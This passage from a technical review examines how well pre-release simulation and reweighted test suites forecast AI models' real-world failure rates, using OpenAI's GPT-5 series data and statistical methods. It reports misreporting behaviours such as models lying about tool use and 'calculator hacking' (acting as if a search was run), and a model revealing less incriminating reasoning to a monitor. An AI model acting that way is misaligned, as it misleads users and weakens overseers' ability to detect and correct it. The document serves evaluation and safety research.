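The forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale across 60 pairs of category and release. According to OpenAI, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

The correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others and a forecast can get a high correlation just by separating the rare ones from the common ones. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2. Both have a median error of a factor of about 1.5.

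The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in failures per 100,000 replies. The last column comes from the straight lines that Williams and colleagues fitted to earlier models' scores on challenging prompts, which exist only for disallowed content.

| Behaviour | Observed | Simulation | No change | Line from challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 |
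| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 23.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | – |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | – |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | – |

Simulation forecast the large rise in lying about tools almost exactly. Its worst miss was calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low, while a guess of no change was about 3 times too low. Simulation also underestimated 8 of the 11 kinds of disallowed content, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates when deciding whether to release a model.

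Williams and colleagues predicted that simulation would beat the no-change guess, but it did not. They scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the observed number of failures. Simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, simulation would do at least this well about two thirds of the time.

A few common behaviours dominate this score. Without fabricated facts, the average would have favoured simulation, and without lying about tools, simulation would have fallen much further behind. The registered GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts was also miscopied as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change guess look less accurate. Correcting the mistake changed the average from favouring simulation (p = 0.20) to favouring the no-change guess.

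Simulation beat the no-change guess in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. OpenAI emphasises the first group because large changes matter most for a release decision. But this selection puts the no-change guess at a disadvantage, because that guess is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every category in the group. A developer also doesn't know before the release which categories will belong to it.

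### The lines fitted to difficult prompts

Simulation beat the fitted lines in six of nine categories. The p-value for this comparison was 0.13 with the March forecasts, the only ones made before the release, and 0.006 with the April forecasts. After the outcomes were known, Williams and colleagues found an error that had made the lines look worse than they were, and the corrected comparison gave p = 0.047. They say that readers should not treat this as a confirmed result.

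Some of the fitted lines gave very inaccurate forecasts. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the challenging prompts for non-violent wrongdoing, while the three earlier models had failed on 8% to 16% of them. The line therefore extrapolated far below its data and gave a forecast 16 times too low. This is covariate shift in the second mapping, the evaluator's own regression. By contrast, the implausible downward slope for violent wrongdoing caused little forecast error, because GPT-5.4's score was within the range of the earlier models' scores.

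A strong ridge penalty on the slope would have prevented the worst error. For non-violent wrongdoing, a completely flat line forecasts the geometric mean of the three past rates, 21.3 per 100,000. That forecast is wrong by a factor of 1.9 instead of 16. The published rates allow the same calculation for all nine categories.

| Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Typical error (geometric mean) |
|---|---|
| Fitted line | about 3 times |
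| Flat line (very strong penalty) | 2.0 times |
| No change from GPT-5.2 | 1.6 times |
| Simulation | 1.5 times |

Extremism accounts for much of the gap between the first two rows, but the flat line still does better with extremism excluded, at 1.6 times against 2.1 times. So the remedy from ridge regression would have helped here, mostly by ignoring the test scores. These results cover only one release, and a flat line can never forecast a change, even when the test correctly detects one.

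### Where the errors came from

A simulated forecast can be wrong because the conversations change or because the simulation is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes for GPT-5.4 with an extra simulation after release, which gave them three rates for each behaviour:

1. the forecast, from GPT-5.4 replying to openings from GPT-5.2's deployment
2. a second simulated rate, from GPT-5.4 replying to openings from its own deployment
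3. the observed rate in GPT-5.4's real replies.

The first two rates come from the same model in the same simulated environment, so they differ only because the openings changed. This is the covariate shift part of the error. The last two come from the same model and the same kind of openings, so they differ because the simulation did not match the real product. If the input is the conversation, this second part is a regression shift. The two parts multiply to give the full error:

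observed / forecast = (second simulated rate / forecast) × (observed / second simulated rate).

Suppose the forecast is 10, the second simulated rate is 15 and the observed rate is 12. The change in openings raised the rate by half, and the difference in environment lowered it by a fifth. The full error is only a factor of 1.2 because these two effects partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation was realistic.

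For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from imperfect simulation of the environment. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this difference.

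The ridge formulas for covariate shift could only help with the first part, which has the same structure as the gap identity. They don't cover a browser tool that behaves differently in a simulation, the kind of problem that caused the worst misses.

The change in openings seems to have mattered more for GPT-5.2. In the published comparison of directions, the forecast for its sexual content was 37.8 per 100,000, based on conversations with GPT-5.1. A second simulated rate, apparently from GPT-5.2's own conversations, was 100.3, and the observed rate was 88.7. For violent wrongdoing, the three rates were 6.2, 26.2 and 24.9. If the second rates do come from GPT-5.2's own conversations, the change in openings multiplied the simulated rates by about 2.7 and 4.2, although changes to the simulation software may also have contributed. In both cases simulation forecast a fall, but the real rate rose.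 Sexual content was the only one of the 13 larger changes whose direction simulation got wrong, and covariate shift probably caused that error.

Using more recent conversations might reduce this part of the error. The GPT-5.4 forecast was based on GPT-5.2 conversations that ended on 31 January, and the measurement of GPT-5.4 began on 12 March. Because rates drift so much within one deployment, Williams and colleagues now think the latest traffic would have been better than a long window.

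### What if the conversations differ more?

Successive ChatGPT models have similar users with similar requests, so the factor of 2.5 measures the effect of a small shift. The gap between a curated test suite and real use can be much larger. For GPT-5.1 and harassment, it was a factor of more than 400. Nobody appears to have split this kind of gap into its parts, which would require running the same model on the suite and on real openings in the same environment. The fitted lines start from a curated suite, but their errors combine the effect of different prompts with the difficulty of fitting a line to three points.

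Hsu and Arnesen found a gap between agents' safety evaluations and real use, which OpenAI is starting to track. A change in the task mix may not be the gap's main cause, since the agents' guesses about the evaluation's purpose seemed to matter.

WildChat allows a cleaner test of a larger shift in conversations. Its public chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2023 and 2024, two to three years before the traffic they stand in for. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies in 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the failure rates with those in real use.

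Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would get 50%. Using much older conversations from a different source made the forecasts noticeably worse but still useful. However, WildChat consists of ordinary chats, so this result is also weak evidence of how accurate forecasts would be if they were based on prompts that testers chose for their difficulty.

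Forecast accuracy varied widely between behaviours. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. For six categories related to tool use, such as lying about tools, the reported errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. However, the paper also reports an average error of only 3.6 times for the misalignment categories, which include these six, so the figure of 37 probably comes from a different averaging method, dominated by a few very large errors. Still, it makes sense that the forecasts were worst for these six categories, because WildChat contains little tool use.

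Old conversations can still reveal a new failure. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, long after users wrote the WildChat prompts, yet GPT-5.1 did it about as often on those prompts as in real use. Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of the simulated ChatGPT replies would also have revealed it before release. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour and they searched after they knew about it.

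WildChat appeals to outside researchers because they can use it without private data. But they usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which some of the graders rely on. In the original study, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1 without the reasoning, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial conversations designed to elicit serious misbehaviour. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.973. This is surprising because most WildChat conversations are short and 3% of the sample consists of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that the WildChat ranking may reflect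 a general tendency towards safe behaviour, or that common, minor failures may largely determine Petri's overall scores.

The researchers acknowledge that a judge from OpenAI may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out the bias. There is also no check against real use for the other companies' models, because those companies' conversations are private.

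### Simulating an agent's tools

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and those files may no longer exist as they were during the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues had a second language model write the tools' responses and tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex. The second model could look up tool responses from the original conversation and others, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, and read network services without changing them.

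To test how realistic this was, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of the same work and asked it to judge which was real. At first it mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all the extra information, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. That result came after eight rounds of improving the instructions for both the simulator and the judge.

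A judge that can't tell the simulated and real versions apart may still miss differences that affect behaviour, so comparing failure rates is a better check. When Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding work, the simulated rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones, just about within the margin of error according to OpenAI. This shows that the environment part of the error can be small even for agents. It does not test the forecast for a new model, which might use the tools in ways GPT-5.4 never did. The record of the original work would then be less help to the simulator.

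### Later forecasts and outside checks

OpenAI still publishes simulated rates in its system cards. In the GPT-5.5 card, it estimated that about 56 in 100,000 of the model's replies would violate the harassment policy. The estimate leaves out other safeguards in the product, so OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower. A lower observed rate would show that the forecast was wrong only if OpenAI measured the replies before those safeguards acted. OpenAI also warned of sometimes significant biases, because simulated and real rates for GPT-5.4 differed even on the same conversations. It forecast a rise in fabricated facts but suggested that the software that removes personal details might be causing false alarms.

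In the same card, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.5 would be slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 as a coding agent, almost entirely in minor ways. For example, GPT-5.5 more often acted when the user had only asked a question. The rate of more serious failures was 0.01% for both models. OpenAI does not appear to have published a check of these forecasts against GPT-5.5's behaviour after release.

In simulations of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra got about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But in the same system card, OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. If the monitor relies on that reasoning, it may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour, which could explain part of the drop. A check after release would have the same problem, so the forecast could look accurate even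 if the monitor missed many failures both times.

A new kind of use is also hard to forecast from old conversations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. During limited internal use, employees saw failures that the pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It then built new evaluations from these failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. Williams and colleagues warn that their good results across the GPT-5 series don't show that simulation would stay accurate after such a jump in what a model can do.

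OpenAI still uses the method, which *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists alongside fixed evaluations, monitoring and adversarial audits. Other developers have published less. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank simulates conversations with its customer-service agents before customers meet them. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the simulations have caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration. Nubank replaces tools that can change a customer's data with artificial responses, so the simulations don't test delays and side effects in the real systems. Nubank uses simulation to screen out bad versions and then relies on live evaluation, so its results don't show how accurately simulation predicts failure rates.

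No independent group appears to have replicated OpenAI's results. Outsiders can run the WildChat version, but only OpenAI has the real conversations needed to check the forecasts. In November 2026, the research organisation Transluce agreed to a six-week pilot in which its staff will work at OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the staff will study how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

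## Can evaluation results be corrected for the deployment task mix?

Deployment simulation requires real conversations, which most evaluators don't have. But they may know roughly how common each kind of task is in deployment. If a model fails more often on some kinds of task than on others, they can use these frequencies to correct the failure rate from an ordinary test suite.

### Weighting each result

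The standard correction is importance weighting. The evaluator weights each result by that kind of task's share of deployment divided by its share of the suite, then averages. Lin, Shi and Wang (2026), in *High-Dimensional Nonsparse Regression under Covariate Shift via Importance-Weighted Partial Least Squares*, state that the weighted average is correct if the suite and deployment differ by a covariate shift and any input that can occur in deployment can also occur in the test data.

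Suppose a suite has 1,000 prompts, of which 950 are routine and 50 are agentic (tasks for an agent).

| Task | Share of suite | Share of deployment | Weight | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 60% | 0.63 | 1% |
| Agentic | 5% | 40% | 8 | 6% |

The raw failure rate is 1.25%. The corrected rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 6% = 3.0%, so the raw rate understates failures in deployment by more than half.

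The correction makes the result less precise, because it now depends heavily on 50 prompts. The effective sample size measures this loss:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The 1,000 weighted results are about as informative as 279 equally weighted ones. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that all results are equally variable, while the agentic results, which have the large weights, vary more. The corrected rate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, the same as for a random sample of 158 real prompts. One more agentic failure would raise the corrected rate by 0.8 points. The simplest remedy is to test more agentic prompts. Adding 200 would cut the standard error to about 0.6 points.

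Kaur lists three conditions for drawing conclusions about deployment from a test: enough results, inputs that represent deployment, and behaviour that generalises beyond the particular prompts. Weighting the results to match the deployment task mix makes the inputs more representative but reduces the effective sample size.

Reweighting can drastically reduce the effective sample size. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reweights stored answers to mathematics problems to estimate how well a model would do if it wrote N answers and kept the one a scoring model rated highest. The effective sample fell from 3,973 prompts at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256 and 10 at N = 512. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of bias in how models respond to requests that would shift power, weighted 24 models by how much people used them. One model got 40% of the weight, and the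 effective number of models was 5.3. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without that model, which is a useful check whenever a few results dominate.

Another option is to cap large weights, as *PinSieve* (2026) does in a production system for checking content quality. In the example, capping the agentic weight at 4 raises the effective sample size to about 543 but lowers the corrected rate to 2.25%, which is too low.

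### Tasks that the suite misses or misrepresents

If a task never appears in the suite, its weight is undefined, because it would be the task's deployment share divided by zero. Suppose 10% of deployment tasks use a new image tool and the suite has no image tasks. If the evaluator leaves out image tasks and rescales the other weights, the corrected rate is still 3.0%. This assumes that image tasks fail as often as the other tasks do on average. Without this assumption, the deployment rate could be anywhere from 2.7%, if image tasks never fail, to 12.7%, if they always do. Testing a small sample of image tasks would narrow this range, but adding prompts for tasks already in the suite would not.

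A suite can also contain the right kinds of task but unrepresentative examples of them. If its agentic prompts are harder than real ones, reweighting multiplies the resulting distortion by eight. For example, if the model fails on only 2% of real agentic tasks, the true deployment rate is 1.4%. The raw rate of 1.25% is much closer to that than the corrected rate of 3.0%. Evaluators should therefore be wary of reweighting a suite built from difficult cases.

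Weighting is most reliable when the evaluators created the mismatch themselves and recorded how they did it. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that people add to AI agents. The researchers deliberately oversampled skills with scripts, which made up 40% of the sample but 11.5% of all 31,132 skills. Weighting lowered the estimated share of skills with flaws from 38.7% to 27.3%. An automated detector had found flaws in 26.1% of the full collection, so the correction seems to have worked.

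The correction worked much less well in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026), which studied whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. The faithfulness score was 0.507 on all problems but about 0.58 on the ones the model answered correctly. Weighting the correct answers by the number of steps in the problem removed only 23% of this gap, and a more flexible version removed 34%. The number of steps evidently didn't capture most of what made the correctly answered problems different. Most of the gap remained even with an effective sample size of 472, so a fairly large effective sample doesn't show that the correction has worked.

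### Predicting failure from task features

An evaluator may want to correct for many features at once, such as a task's length, its subject and the tools it needs. If every combination of features got its own weight, there would soon be combinations with no evaluation prompts. The evaluator can instead fit a ridge regression that predicts failure from these features, then average its predictions over deployment tasks.

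This is a version of the second mapping, in which the evaluator fits the regression, but the data points are one model's graded replies instead of a series of models. The ridge formulas apply more literally here than to a language model, because the evaluator chooses fixed features and fits their coefficients by penalised least squares.

Measure every feature from its average in the suite, and let x̄_D be the average feature vector in deployment. With fitted coefficients b, the forecast is

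suite failure rate + x̄_Dᵀb.

Apart from sampling error in the suite's failure rate, the squared error of this forecast is (x̄_Dᵀδ)², where δ is again the error vector.

This differs from excess risk, δᵀΣ_Dδ, because errors on individual prompts can cancel in an average. For instance, if deployment prompts vary more in length than test prompts but have the same average length, an error in the length coefficient doesn't affect the forecast. The forecast error depends mostly on how far the averages move and whether they move in a direction where the coefficients are wrong.

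In the example with 1,000 prompts, the only feature is 1 for agentic tasks and 0 for routine ones. Its average rises from 0.05 in the evaluation to 0.40 in deployment, so x̄_D is 0.35. Without a penalty, the fitted coefficient is 5 percentage points and the forecast is 1.25% + 0.35 × 5% = 3.0%, the same as with weighting. A ridge penalty shrinks the coefficient and moves the forecast towards the raw rate of 1.25%. With λ at about 0.036, the forecast matches the one from capping the agentic weight at 4.

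| Estimate | Average forecast | Average error | Random error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 1.25% | −1.75 | 0.35 | 1.78 |
| Ridge with λ = 0.036, or weights capped at 4 | 2.25% | −0.75 | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| Full weighting, or no penalty | 3.00% | 0 | 1.36 | 1.36 |

Errors are in percentage points, and the total is the root mean square. The penalised forecast is the most accurate overall, but it is too low on average. A developer deciding whether to release a model may prefer the noisier estimate, since underestimating failures is usually worse than overestimating them.

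Cross-validation on the test suite alone is also an unreliable way to choose the penalty. Kouw and Loog (2016), in *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift*, simulated a ridge classifier whose target data had four times the variance of its training data within each class. Validation on data like the training data gave an average penalty of 4, while the best penalty for the target data was about 296. Weighting the validation data by the exact density ratio raised the average penalty only to 77. Their experiment concerns predictions for individual cases, so the best penalty for forecasting the average could be different.

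### When there are many features

*Risk-Calibrated Balancing for High-Dimensional Causal Extrapolation* (Yang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) combines weighting with ridge regression. The method starts with any weights that add up to one, then uses a ridge fit to correct for the remaining difference in average features. The paper uses data from untreated people to estimate how treated people would have done without the treatment. The same algebra applies if the test suite takes the place of the untreated people and deployment takes the place of the treated people.

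They derive an exact formula for the expected squared error of the estimated average:

b² × (squared distance between the weighted test average and the true deployment average) + σ²/n_eff.

Here b² is the mean squared true coefficient, and the distance and n_eff are calculated from the weights after the ridge correction. A small penalty brings the two averages closer but concentrates the weights, which lowers n_eff. The best penalty balances these effects.

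The formula holds for any sample size, but it averages over true coefficients with no preferred direction. For a particular β, the first term becomes the square of the difference in averages along β. As with the ridge formula, knowing how the inputs differ is therefore not enough without also knowing β.

Yang, Lei and colleagues also study what happens when the numbers of features and examples grow together. Unless the average features in evaluation and deployment are already very close, the main part of the error depends on deployment only through its average features, while its covariance matrix and the number of deployment examples have a smaller effect. If the difference in averages doesn't shrink as the sample grows, the error may never vanish. The proof covers weights chosen without looking at the features, but in simulations the pattern also held approximately for weights fitted to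 them.

Two of their applications show how hard balancing can be. In a job-training study, they used 727 people from a national survey, described by 171 features, to represent trainees. One weighting method brought the average features close together but left an effective sample size of only 14.9. In a gene-expression study, they had 48 control profiles and 500 features. When they made the groups less alike, the effective number of controls fell from 48.0 to 10.8. Standard weighting then concentrated on even fewer profiles, yet reduced the difference in averages by at most about 4%. Because 48 profiles can vary in at most 47 directions, no weighting of them can match a shift across 500.

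Evaluators who use text embeddings could have the same problem, since a safety suite may have fewer prompts than the embedding has dimensions. Ridge regression keeps the estimate stable but gives no information about directions the prompts don't cover.

Yang, Lei and colleagues choose the penalty by using a separate sample of the target group's features to estimate the error for that group. They compared two versions of this method with cross-validation on the source data, and one of these versions had the lowest excess error in all 48 simulated set-ups. In the job-training study, they also made the survey group less like the trainees, by two different amounts. Under the larger shift, their method's error was 37% lower than that of one standard set of weights without the ridge correction.

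### Which assumptions fit yes-or-no failures?

The theory assumes that the average outcome is linear in the features and that the noise has the same variance everywhere. The second assumption is wrong because each outcome is 0 or 1, so its variance is p(1 − p), which depends on the failure probability p. In the example, this variance is 0.0099 for routine tasks and 0.0564 for agentic ones. If the evaluator uses the suite's average noise variance as σ² in σ²/n_eff, the resulting standard error is 0.66 percentage points, less than half the true 1.36. If outcomes are independent, the evaluator can get the correct variance of the estimate by multiplying each prompt's squared weight by its own p(1 − p) and adding up the results.

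Assuming linearity is harmless when the features only record which kind of task each prompt is, because the fit then estimates a separate failure rate for each kind. The assumption matters for features such as the number of steps in a task. Suppose the failure rate is 0.1% times the square of the number of steps. If all tasks have five steps, the model fails on 2.5% of them. If half have one step and half have nine, the average is still five, but the model fails on 4.1%. A regression on the number of steps alone would miss this difference. The ridge method allows the squared number of steps to be added as a feature, which makes the relation linear in the features.

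Three other assumptions need care:

- Coefficients with no preferred direction imply that each feature is as likely to lower failures as to raise them. An evaluator probably expects agentic tasks to fail more often, and shrinking that coefficient towards zero discards this knowledge.
- The prediction intervals assume normally distributed noise. They are unreliable for a suite with about a dozen failures.
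- The large-sample formulas again assume independent entries, which distinct task types violate.

Yes-or-no outcomes do satisfy the requirement that outcomes have no heavy tails, since they can't be larger than 1.

### Combining weighting with regression

Weighting fails if the weights are wrong, and regression fails if its predictions are wrong. A doubly robust estimator uses both and gives the right answer in large samples if either one is correct:

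average predicted failure on deployment inputs + weighted average of (actual − predicted failure) on test results.

Suppose a regression correctly predicts a 1% failure rate on routine tasks but predicts 4% on agentic tasks, where the true rate is 6%. If 40% of deployment tasks are agentic, its predictions average 2.2%. The test results show that its agentic predictions are 2 points too low, so correct weights add 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 points, for a total of 3.0%. If the regression had been right, this correction would average zero even with wrong weights. If the regression is wrong and the agentic weight is 4 instead of 8, the correction is only 0.4 points and the estimate is 2.6%. The remaining error is the product of the regression's error and the error in the weights, so it is small when both are small.

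Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend this approach to cases where the evaluator knows the outcome for only some of the test cases. For example, a developer may grade most of the replies that a filter flags but few of the others. Each graded result then needs a second weight, one divided by its chance of being graded. A reply with a 2% chance of an audit counts 50 times. The method requires four assumptions:

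1. Among cases with the same recorded features, the choice of which to grade is unrelated to the outcome.
2. The change from test data to deployment is a covariate shift.
3. Every kind of case has some chance of being graded.
4. No kind of case is more than a fixed number of times as common in deployment as in the test data.

Nobody can check the first two from the available data.

Ulichney and Coston tested the estimator on a database of over 200,000 intensive-care admissions. They trained a model on one hospital's patients and estimated its error at three hospitals whose patients differed in age or ethnicity. In the main experiment, they simulated the outcomes so that they knew the true error, and made outcomes harder to observe for older patients, who were at higher risk. Their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. However, at each of two hospitals, a method that made only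 one of the corrections was about as accurate overall, and at the third the results were too uncertain to rank the methods. When they simulated a regression shift, every method became biased, so this estimator wouldn't correct for the effects of evaluation awareness.

The clearest evidence on generative AI comes from *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025). The paper estimates the average rating that people would give a system's replies in deployment, using ratings from a different mix of people and conversations. Its regression also uses ratings from a language model playing a particular kind of person. In the table, coverage is how often a 95% interval contained the true average.

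| Method | Error in helpfulness (1–100) | Coverage | Error in harmfulness (1–4) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Regression alone | 0.83 | 2% | 0.05 | 4% |
| Combined | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

Weighting alone was worse than no correction. Guerdan and colleagues estimated the weights from 15-dimensional summaries of text embeddings and from the raters' characteristics, which is much harder than counting two kinds of prompt. They also divided by the number of results instead of by the sum of the weights. If the estimated weights were too small on average, dividing this way would have scaled down the whole score, which could explain the 25-point error. The data were partly artificial, with GPT-5 standing in for the human raters of helpfulness, so the method may do worse in practice.

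Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, address the cost of grading. Experts grade a random part of the suite, while cheap signals, such as an AI judge's scores and the model's stated confidence, cover all of it. Their deployment-weighted score is

weighted failure rate on graded prompts − βᵀ(weighted average signals on graded prompts − weighted average signals on all prompts).

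(They use accuracy, but the formula is the same for failures.) Here β is a set of ridge coefficients that predict outcomes from signals, not the true coefficients of the earlier sections. The term in brackets measures whether the graded prompts happen to look unusually good or bad. It tends to zero in large samples even if the judge is biased, so the signals can reduce noise without shifting the result towards the judge's scores.

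If experts grade a fraction π of the suite and the signals explain a fraction R² of the variation in weighted outcomes, the variance falls by a factor of 1/(1 − (1 − π)R²). With 100 graded prompts out of 1,000 and R² = 0.6, the estimate is about as precise as one from 217 graded prompts without the signals. Even perfect signals could only match the precision of grading the whole suite. In the example, that still leaves a standard error of 1.4 points because the suite has so few agentic prompts.

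Zhang and colleagues tested an estimator related to the deployment-weighted score, but not that score itself. It estimates accuracy at each level of some property, such as difficulty, and they tested it on eight benchmarks with three models. With 50 to 200 of 500 items graded, its squared error was on average 5.5 times lower than with expert grades alone, compared with 2.6 times lower for the best alternative.

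### Who has the data on real use?

These methods need different amounts of information about deployment.

| Method | Information needed from real use |
|---|---|
| Importance weighting; Zhang and colleagues' score | Share of each kind of task |
| Ridge forecast | Average of each feature |
| Yang, Lei and colleagues' tuning | Features of a sample of real inputs |
| Ulichney and Coston | Features of real inputs, without outcomes |
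| Guerdan and colleagues | Real inputs and the system's replies, without human ratings |

AI companies have all of this, except a new model's replies to real users before its release. Outsiders mostly have published task shares. *AgentHabit* (2026) used four public releases of Anthropic's Economic Index, which together list 2,821 kinds of request. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) reports task shares from ChatGPT conversations between January 2025 and June 2026. A model classified the conversations, so no researcher read any messages. Outsiders can use such statistics while users' privacy stays protected.

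However, published categories rarely match those in a safety suite. The ChatGPT study used 64 categories from the freelance marketplace Upwork. It excluded schoolwork, unclear requests and anything that didn't fit a category, which left 36,896 of roughly 100,000 sampled conversations. Its categories describe the work people want done, not how likely a request is to lead to harm.

The unit used to measure the task mix also matters. In *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), the AI worked mostly autonomously in 18.2% of about 245,000 conversations. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), agentic requests made up 52.2% of tokens by April 2026. The two papers use different data and different definitions of agentic work, but an evaluator could plausibly use either figure. The first would put the corrected failure rate in the example at 1.9% and the second at 3.6%. An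 agentic task usually uses many more tokens than a simple question, so an evaluator who wants a failure rate per task needs the share of tasks, not of tokens.

Without usage data, evaluators have to guess the deployment task mix. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives four benchmarks illustrative weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, then checks how the results change under other weights. This check matters because *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that the mix of test items affects which model ranks highest. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends reweighting well-known benchmarks by their deployment mix, which requires usage shares and separate scores for each task or subject.

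Developers could provide those separate scores without revealing anything about their users. If they published failure rates and sample sizes for each kind of task, a hospital or a bank could weight the rates by its own task mix, which may differ greatly from the developer's average. A developer with real conversations has less need for these corrections before a release because it can use deployment simulation instead.

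## Does the theory help with rare and severe harms?

Correcting for the task mix works only if the test produced some failures to reweight. For the most severe harms, such as useful help with a biological weapon, a test may produce none, and a handful of failures in deployment could still be disastrous. The ridge formulas are of little help here because they predict average squared error, which can be the same for two models with very different rates of extreme error.

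### Average error and extreme error

Suppose each reply has a harm score that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and harm occurs when the score is above 4 or below -4. This happens in about 6.3 of every 100,000 replies. If a shift in the prompts raises the variance to 1.5, the mean squared score rises by only half, but harm occurs in about 109 of every 100,000 replies, about 17 times as often.

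For a trained linear model with normally distributed inputs, the prediction error is also normally distributed, with variance δᵀΣδ. With the excess risk in evaluation and deployment, one can therefore do the same calculation for large prediction errors. But the calculation assumes a normal distribution, and covariance matrices aren't enough to check that assumption, because they measure how much features vary but not how often they take extreme values. The table shows three kinds of score with the same two variances.

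| Distribution of the score | Harms per 100,000 at variance 1 | Harms per 100,000 at variance 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 | 109 |
| Mixture of a common task and a rare one | 574 | 1,147 |
| Two equally likely values, one positive and one negative | 0 | 0 |

In the mixture, scores are normal within each task, with variance 0.5 on the common task and 50.5 on the rare one. The shift raises the rare task's share of prompts from 1% to 2%. A developer who assumed a single normal distribution would greatly underestimate the harm rate and greatly overestimate its growth. If the developer assumed nothing about the distribution's shape, Chebyshev's inequality (a general limit on how often a quantity can be far from its mean) would allow any harm rate from zero to about 9.4% at a variance of 1.5.

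Squared error is also a bad way to score forecasts of rare events. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, a forecast of zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁰. A forecast of 10% when the truth is 11% has a squared error a million times as large, though it is far more useful. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a score based mainly on relative error. The score stays finite when the forecast is zero, and the user can set how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. In the paper's experiments, the best estimation method depended on this setting, because some methods tended to overestimate.

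### How much can a clean result show?

A developer can also try to measure the harm rate directly, but a test with no failures may provide very little evidence. Kaur calculates how far such a clean result should shift the odds between two hypotheses, a harm rate of p and a harm rate of half that. After n independent prompts without harm, the odds of the higher rate change by a factor of

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

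With AdvBench's 520 prompts and a p of 1 in 1,000, this factor is 0.77. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of 44%.

| Higher harm rate | Clean prompts needed to halve its odds | Clean prompts needed to cut its odds to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
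| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

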